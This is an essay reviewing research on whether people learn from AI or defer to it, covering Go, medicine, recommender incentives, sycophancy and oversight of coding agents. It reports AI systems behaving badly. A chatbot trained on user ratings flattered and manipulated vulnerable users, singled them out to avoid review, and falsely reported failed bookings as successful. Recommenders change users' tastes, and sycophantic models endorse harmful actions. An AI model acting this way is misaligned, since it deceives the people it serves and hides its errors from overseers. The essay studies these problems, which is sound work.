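The players had evidently learned something they could use in unfamiliar positions, rather than only memorising the program's moves. About 40 percent of their moves matched the program's first choice, but the other 60 percent improved as well. Their replies to opponents who departed from the program's line also improved, as did their moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 percent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence. Experts can learn this way in chess too. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* reports that after four leading grandmasters studied positions illustrating ideas from the program AlphaZero, they found more of its moves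 and showed that they understood its plans.

When a program judges how good the moves are, playing more like a program may count as improvement by definition, but it also helps people win. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* found that in games between humans, the winners' moves were closer to the AI's than the losers' moves were. The difference was small but consistent over nearly a million moves.

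There is also reasonable evidence that AI caused the improvement. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared professionals' moves with those of a Go program. *Computers and chess masters*, which reports the results, puts the eventual gain at about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. It also describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

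It is less clear whether Go play became uniform. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of AI programs much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, makes the AI's choice more than 37 percent of the time. That figure alone means little, because a study by Shin and colleagues found that human moves matched the AI's about 40 percent of the time in records going back to 1950, though the two figures may come from different methods.

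AI looks less important over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,000 games since 1600 and found that AI had disrupted openings only modestly and briefly. Openings had become less varied as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) points out that this was under way before superhuman AI, so attributing it to AI requires separating the program's effect from that of the networks through which its moves spread. Beheim's measures use only the first two moves of a game, so they would miss uniformity that appears later in play. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that online chess players with more AI feedback had less varied openings as a group, but this matters more for whole populations than for any one player's decisions.

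The most recent study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), looks beyond openings and measures how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. When they are strongly connected, a single move can affect several fights at once. Professionals now keep more of these connected fights open than they did before 2016, and in this respect they play more like the engines. But the trend began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then levelled off. Players' errors still mount as fights accumulate, while the engines seem to keep theirs low, so the style people have adopted suits the engines better.

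### Telling learning from loss

The Go players and the people who kept misjudging tissue samples both moved toward an AI, so the amount of movement can't distinguish learning from loss. Three questions do better:

- Is the decision better by the person's own standards?
- Would she endorse the change on reflection, knowing how it came about?
- Could she still choose otherwise?

Go players have learned by the standard of the first question, because they want to win and now play better. The people who picked up a bias about faces or tissue samples have not, because they were trying to answer correctly and the bias made them less accurate. But the dot experiment suggests that a person can't settle this question by introspection. The accurate and the biased algorithm moved people's judgements equally, and people underestimated the biased one's influence. Settling the question requires comparing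 decisions with the truth. Where there is no agreed truth, as with basic income, the first question can't be answered and we have to rely on the others.

The second question includes how the change came about, because people who have changed their minds usually endorse their new opinions. That was the weakness in Kanwal and Tran's proposal that people should approve of an outcome under the preferences they end up with. Hackenburg and colleagues found that when more of their partner's claims were false, people were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up. Someone who endorses her new view straight after such a conversation should therefore learn which claims were false and then reconsider it. In the box experiment, a person who gave up a dollar might well defend her choice until she heard that no AI had predicted anything.

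People can also regret a change that improves their decisions by some measure. Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat, said that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." The remark is from Michelle Kim's 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, as quoted by towforce on the chess forum TalkChess. Lee's objection means that some Go players wanted more from the game than winning, and that a measure of move quality doesn't capture what else they wanted. It doesn't mean that they have lost control of their decisions.

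The third question is what a person can do in practice. A Go professional can play an opening that the programs rate poorly, but he risks losing to rivals who avoid such openings. The participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments faced no penalty for disagreeing with the AI. They knew the rule, and most had seen the AI break it. One way to test people's freedom to disagree is to remove the AI and see whether their decisions recover. In the third experiment, participants' decisions hardly recovered over the next 40 samples.

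## Do AI systems learn to encourage deference?

In most of those experiments, only the people changed. For the erosion view to hold, training must also change AI systems in ways that increase deference. Systems that learn from approval learn to please people, and people often approve of conversations in which they defer to the AI's judgement. But nobody has yet shown that a system in public use has learned to make its users more deferential over time.

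### Two ways to improve a prediction

Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The recommender can score better by making better predictions or by making readers easier to predict. If it shows angry partisan stories until moderate readers come to like them or leave, its accuracy rises. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An algorithm causes such a shift when its own behaviour changes the data it later receives. The shift can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents the collisions it warns about.

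An AI system can learn to encourage harmful deference without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. But the training procedure has to be able to detect the benefit. A recommender that learns only from immediate clicks, for example, gets no credit for making a reader more predictable the next day. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and found that changing the training procedure can reveal it even when the goal stays the same.

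The researchers' clearest test is a simple game. On each turn a program either defects, which earns it half a point more at once, or cooperates, which earns it a full point more on the next turn. The researchers set the program to learn only from the present turn, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. But when they trained a large population of these programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many programs cooperated. They still learned only from the present turn, but the copying favoured programs whose earlier choices had left them better off. A company that keeps whichever chatbot version brings users back most often selects in a similar way.

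In a simulated news site, the same selection made the recommender accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the simulation so that readers came to like whatever they saw, so it can't show that real readers do. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that stronger systems are more likely to exploit the effect. The researchers also tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment on every turn, so that another program benefited from its influence. This largely worked in the small games but not on the news site.

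### When changing a taste pays more than serving it

A made-up example illustrates the incentive. A video app suggests one programme each evening, and its developer trains it to maximise the viewer's ratings. The viewer gives documentaries 6 points and shows about people quarrelling 2 points. After she watches the quarrelling shows for ten evenings, her taste changes permanently, and she gives them 9 points and documentaries 3.

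Over n evenings, serving her original taste earns 6n points. Changing it earns 2 points on each of the first ten evenings and 9 on each evening after that, for a total of 9n − 70. Serving her original taste earns more over 23 evenings (138 points to 137), but changing it earns more over 24 (146 to 144) and over 30 (200 to 180). Training that adds up ratings over 24 or more evenings therefore favors changing her taste, even if nothing in the training specifies what she ought to watch.

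Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in general form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences can change, including through the AI's actions. They prove a result for cases where a person can change from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than any average they would give before it, a system that maximizes the sum of ratings, each counted as given at the time, does best by causing the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. In the video app, the average is 9 after the change and 6 before it.

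Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing a system's planning horizon removes some bad incentives and can introduce others. With a short horizon, an app that counts only tonight's rating will choose the documentary, just as Oberman's impatient adviser always answers. But clickbait earns a click tonight and loses the site its readers' trust next week, and only a system with a longer horizon would account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

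### Whose preferences should count

Whether the app served the viewer badly depends on which of her tastes is used to judge it. By her original taste, 30 evenings of quarrels are worth 60 points and 30 of documentaries are worth 180. By her new taste, the quarrels are worth 270 and the documentaries 90. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing between such judgments and found a drawback in each.

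| What the system maximises | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ratings by the person's preferences at each moment | Changing the person can pay |
| Ratings of the whole period by her final preferences | Changing her pays even sooner, because her early objections no longer count |
| Ratings by her initial preferences | She can become stuck with them, or unhappy with what they lead to |
| Ratings by the preferences she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her badly |
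| Ratings at each moment, with her preferences developing as they would have without the AI | The system may be able to do very little |
| The immediate rating only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Ratings by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set, and serving it can still lead her away from it |
| Only behaviour that every set of preferences she could come to hold rates at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be all that is left |

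The third rule fails even though it looks safest, since a system that ignores any change in preferences seems to have no reason to cause one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding them to him, and if he drifts away it will try to bring him back. Asking him about his preferences again every year may not help, because he will say he wants more of the same. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he succeeds, and he then finds that he hates life as a poet.

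According to the paper, ordinary training on human feedback most resembles the second rule. People judge an answer after reading it, so they rate it higher if it persuades them that it is good, whether by sound reasoning or by flattery.

These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the system knows exactly how a person's preferences will change. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with complete knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

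### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The chatbot was a small model that had already gone through safety training. When the users rewarded indulgence, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users in bad habits they wanted to keep. It also learned to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

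Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and it behaved properly with everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have had a 36 percent chance of seeing none from those users. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language than they had before this training.

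The researchers tried two remedies during training, with disappointing results. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can produce, but not how often real people give it. The simulated vulnerable users were also easier to spot than real ones would be, because the researchers had a model write backgrounds for them that implied they were gullible.

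The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a milder case with real users. According to OpenAI, several changes, including a reward signal based on users' ratings, each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time but did not require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy.

Both sides can cite this episode, because approval helped produce a model that pleased people against their interests, but people noticed and reversed it within days. They noticed partly because the change was abrupt, and a shift spread over ten releases would have been harder to see. The company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when ratings look good.

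OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help against flattery that people soon tire of. But it would not protect the viewer in the video example, because the app is rewarded for her long-term satisfaction, which it can raise by changing her taste.

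### A million and a half real conversations

The best evidence on actual use comes from Sharma and colleagues. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these effects. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or draft a public comment that she sends although it misstates her opinion.

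The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the person. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

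Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). They found no sign of distorted value judgements, though someone who has adopted another's values may have no regret to express.

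The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who mainly asks for advice about her marriage.

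Claude seldom started these exchanges. When beliefs were at risk, the user usually brought the belief and Claude endorsed it. Claude rarely invented one itself. When value judgements were at risk, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answer. These users deferred to Claude, but they arrived ready to do so, and the transcripts don't show that Claude caused it.

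Sharma and colleagues also examined another 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions each received a thumbs-up more often than average. Those with signs that beliefs had been distorted were also rated above average, while those with signs of distorted value judgements or actions were rated much lower. The low ratings are partly a matter of definition, because the researchers often looked for regret as the sign of distortion. Even so, ratings seem to help developers detect only the harms that users notice, since conversations with unnoticed harms appear to be rated above average.

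The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so changes in subject can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models improve, people also have fewer obvious failures to complain about, so these conversations make up a larger share of those they rate.

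The study's design makes it impossible to tell which of these explanations is right. It covers only single conversations, so it can't show whether people become more deferential over time. It also doesn't compare Claude with a friend, who might have been just as quick to agree. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging answer. All the conversations were with Claude, and two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, the company that makes it.

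Another experiment tested the training signal itself. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used an ordinary preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected barely changed as the sets grew. This is evidence against the claim that approval training pushes steadily toward deference, at least for this preference model, but it also means the training signal did little to discourage such answers.

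### From agreement to trust

A sycophantic AI system gives way to its users, so they can easily overrule it. If sycophancy still increases deference to the system, it probably does so by building trust that users later extend to other advice.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made them less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, people also rated the sycophantic AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often,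 which may be one reason people became less willing to make up. The "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated willingness to use the AI again, not to an inability to manage without it.

Agreement can also build up within one conversation, without any retraining. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *Technological folie à deux*. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot, which adapts to what has already been said, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot's next reply starts from the stronger version. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Two of the researchers have seen similar cases in British mental health clinics.

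They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Since no real person took part and the researchers told the chatbot what personality to adopt, this shows only that a chatbot can adapt in this way. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorted beliefs fit the description better, because most of them escalated. In such conversations, the user loses control because the AI she consults to check a belief repeats it back to her with more confidence, not because she follows the AI's lead.

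### Where sycophancy comes from and whether training can remove it

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on the idea that developers can fix sycophancy by changing the stage that trains models on approval. The study tested three small open models after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce the answers that people or other models prefer. The table shows the percentage of responses that were socially sycophantic, such as those that validated a user's feelings or accepted a doubtful premise.

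| Model | After text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase came from imitation. The researchers also used two other tests, for nine comparisons in all. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

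Approval may still be the original cause. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so the models trained on those answers may have picked up their habits by imitation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also found that the preferred answers in the training data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones for all three models. Neither explanation fits the largest rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, from 81.8 to 93.5 percent, which came in a last stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

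Other researchers disagree about what such tests measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers fails to separate the pressure a user's claim puts on a model from how firmly the model held its answer, and that later training mostly alters the firmness. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which, before the later stages of training, models largely kept a correct answer under a bare challenge, but afterwards gave it up. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, points to evidence that results depend on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. Researchers also usually have another model score the responses without checking its scores against human judgement.

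Substantial sycophancy remains by any of these measures. Under repeated pushback, the final versions of Yang and colleagues' three models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 43 to 68 percent of cases. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that two larger open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, sided with the user's philosophical opinion 59.7 and 84 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be neutral. The leading commercial models of late 2026 may do better or worse, but outsiders can't trace the cause of their sycophancy because their makers don't release the intermediate versions.

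Some newer remedies alter the internals of a model that has already been trained. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) retrained only the neurons most closely linked to sycophancy in two small models, using very little data, and reduced sycophancy on four tests. Another method, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern that accompanies sycophancy, without retraining. When Yang and colleagues tried this on 20 prompts, sycophancy scores fell by 5 to 11 points out of 100 and the answers stayed coherent, though only the largest drop was clearly more than chance. They themselves recommend choosing better training examples from the start.

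A less sycophantic model should confirm people's mistakes less often, but it might not reduce their deference. In the fictional triage example, Anna came to rely on the tool even though it never flattered her.

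## Does the ability to reject bad advice survive long use?

Some people expect long use of an AI system to weaken users' ability to catch its errors, while others expect users to keep that ability and apply it more selectively. The evidence is mixed. People accept a great deal of wrong advice from the first day, and some doctors may do worse without AI after a few months of using it. But experienced programmers who let an AI agent run without approval also interrupt it more often. Nobody has yet followed the same people for years and counted how many of a system's errors they catch.

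### Doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021, and after that the date of a colonoscopy determined whether doctors used it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises their results, which appeared in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and in 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones. The margin of error is wide, and the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000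 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

Critics doubt that AI caused the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of equal length, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. That would be less worrying, because a changed habit is easier to reverse than a lost skill.

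Another figure from the same centres supports the critics. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the later examinations in which they used AI, compared with 28.4 percent before they had AI. Such tools usually raise detection, so if the doctors had only become dependent on the tool, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before. The gap is small enough to be chance, but something else may have lowered detection in the later examinations, both with and without AI.

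The mix of patients doesn't explain the decline. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up. But Zhou warns of other differences between the groups and notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

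| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect goes away once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI much, since it gave them no measurable help.

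The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of these doctors contributed 25 or fewer examinations to that phase.

Both studies measured how well doctors work alone, not how well they reject bad advice. The two abilities are probably related, because a doctor who searches less carefully will also overlook more of the growths that the AI fails to mark. Zhou cites an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the image when a detection tool was running. Automation bias can mean missing something because the machine gave no warning, as well as following a wrong suggestion.

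### Skills that fade and skills that never form

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years, the longest exposure to automation in this literature. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but the case makes it plausible that deskilling happens over a period much longer than any trial.

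People new to a task may never acquire the skill. Lenharo also reports a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an assistant's work. The quiz followed a single task, though, and people who use an assistant every day might learn from later tasks what they missed in this one.

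Students show a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that pupils retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, a decline that calculators and search engines had not produced. It suggests that this is because a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the pupil to work out what to calculate. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a software engineering student who gave AI the most control over the parts of a project they knew least about. The AI then changed so many things at once that the student could no longer tell whether it was on the right track, and the program never worked. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people are most tempted to delegate the tasks whose results they are least able to judge.

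De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether child-welfare hotline workers who start after the tool arrives will also correct its errors. These findings bear on that question. If newcomers learn less when a machine supplies the answer, an organisation could lose its ability to check the machine's advice even if none of its existing staff get worse at checking it.

### Accepting wrong advice from the start

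A person who accepts bad advice may have lost the ability to judge it or may not have tried. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. It contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of the work but keeps reasoning about the whole, like a driver who uses satellite navigation but chooses the destination herself.

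The researchers gave people seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people tried such puzzles, and two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

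People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of that influence, though it understates the harm to those who asked, because people consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. Access also raised people's average confidence to 77 percent, compared with 65 percent without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

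Another experiment by Shaw and Nave suggests that much of the problem was lack of effort. They told some of the 450 participants after every puzzle whether they had been right, and paid them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. These people rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 64 percent of them were right, compared with 42 percent of the others, so people in the ordinary condition evidently had some ability they weren't using. Beck and colleagues found that bonus pay alone made no consistent difference, so the immediate feedback may have mattered more than the money, though the tasks were very different. Even with both feedback and pay, people followed more than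 half of the wrong answers.

Effort doesn't explain every failure. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. In some cases they saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. They performed 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

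Misleading AI predictions led nurses to mistake emergencies for routine cases and routine cases for emergencies. Nurses without AI found the AI's worst cases easy, so the two should have made up for each other's weaknesses. But the nurses could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and its prediction seems to have changed how they read the rest of the patient's data. Morey and colleagues report that the nurses weren't lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

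*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and concluded that the drug worked better on them. Physicians who distrusted AI did this as much as those who liked it. This result conflicts with Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics catch more errors, and with Shaw and Nave's finding that people with more trust in AI are more likely to follow its wrong answers. Scepticism may protect people only when they can check the AI's answer against something, such as a table in a company report. The physicians had to infer the drug's effect from patients they were already treating differently because of the AI.

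People also disregard good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an older model, scored 76 percent on difficult diagnoses and physicians without it scored 74, while the model alone scored 92. The physicians with access clearly did not adopt whatever the model proposed. But ignoring advice that is mostly right doesn't show that they would have caught its errors. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, and that nobody has established how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

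### From approving to interrupting

The best evidence that oversight can change form as people gain experience comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for its users. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

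People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

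We would expect this pattern if people keep the power to reject, and it counts against the simplest version of the erosion view, in which people stop intervening. But it doesn't settle how well they supervise. A beginner can stop a bad action by refusing permission, while someone who has switched to automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even while total interventions fell, and Anthropic gives no figures for refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder projects that need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start, since those who disliked the agent will have left long before.

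Above all, the interruption rate doesn't measure how well users catch mistakes. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 20 percent of turns, a user who interrupts 9 percent of turns catches fewer than half of the mistakes. If the agent makes one in 5 percent of turns, the same user could catch them all. Anthropic's data don't include how often the agent was wrong or whether people interrupted at the right moments.

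On Anthropic's public programming interface, where other companies build their own agents, people were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. They had some involvement in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, but mistakes are also likely to be hardest to see in complex tasks. The overall figure of 73 percent is an upper limit, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It also doesn't measure whether the people involved would have noticed a mistake.

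Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is compatible with the rise in interruptions among outside users, because that figure compares users with different amounts of experience, while this one tracks a company's staff as the tool improved. The staff probably intervened less partly because the agent needed less help. But a Claude model judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so a mistake that both the staff and the model missed would have counted as a success.

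Software is also an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can run a program to see whether it works and can usually restore the previous version if it doesn't. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A triage nurse who steps in only after something goes wrong may be too late.

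### When fewer catches do no harm

Even if people catch a smaller share of errors, the results may improve. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and people catch 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. Years later, the AI makes only 10 errors in the same number of decisions, and people, who have grown less careful, catch 40 percent, so 6 get through. Oversight is half as effective, but the people affected by the decisions are better off. They would be better off even if nobody checked, because only 10 errors would get through.

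Here the share of errors missed tripled, from 20 to 60 percent, but the number of errors fell tenfold, so fewer went uncaught. In the fictional hospital, the share missed rose about as much but the number of errors only halved, so more errors reached patients.

Something like the favourable trade has happened in breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent. Clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it, and cancers found between screening rounds were no more common. This would count as a loss if we measured only the amount of human scrutiny.

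The trade can turn bad in several ways that don't show up in the number of missed errors. One is that the remaining errors may be the severe ones. Suppose an ordinary error does one unit of harm, one of the original 100 errors does 100 units, and the AI's improvement removes 90 ordinary errors but leaves the severe one. The expected harm from missed errors then rises from about 40 units (0.2 × 99 + 0.2 × 100) to about 65 (0.6 × 9 + 0.6 × 100), even though the number of missed errors falls from 20 to 6.

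Errors may also share a cause. If the 10 remaining errors are independent and a person has a 40 percent chance of catching each one, she has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.6^10) of missing them all, so she will almost certainly catch at least one and can raise the alarm. But if all 10 come from a single blind spot that she either recognises or doesn't, she has a 60 percent chance of missing every one. She misses 6 on average in both cases, but in the second she will often have no sign that anything is wrong.

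The last danger is that the system itself changes. An update might bring the old errors back, or the system might meet a kind of case it has never handled before. People would then face the original number of errors with their reduced ability to catch them:

| | At the start | Later | Later, after a bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors per 1,000 decisions | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Share people catch | 80% | 40% | 40% |
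| Errors that get through | 20 | 6 | 60 |

A change in what the system aims for would be worse, because it could also make the error count unreliable. For example, if a triage tool became better at winning nurses' acceptance, the vendor's log would record fewer errors while patients did worse. The tool might also make its mistakes where people can't see them, like the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment that reported failed bookings as successful. Even if people caught 40 percent of ordinary mistakes, we couldn't infer from that how many hidden ones they would catch. Some loss of vigilance is therefore acceptable in exchange for a better tool only while someone can still find out that the tool is no longer better.

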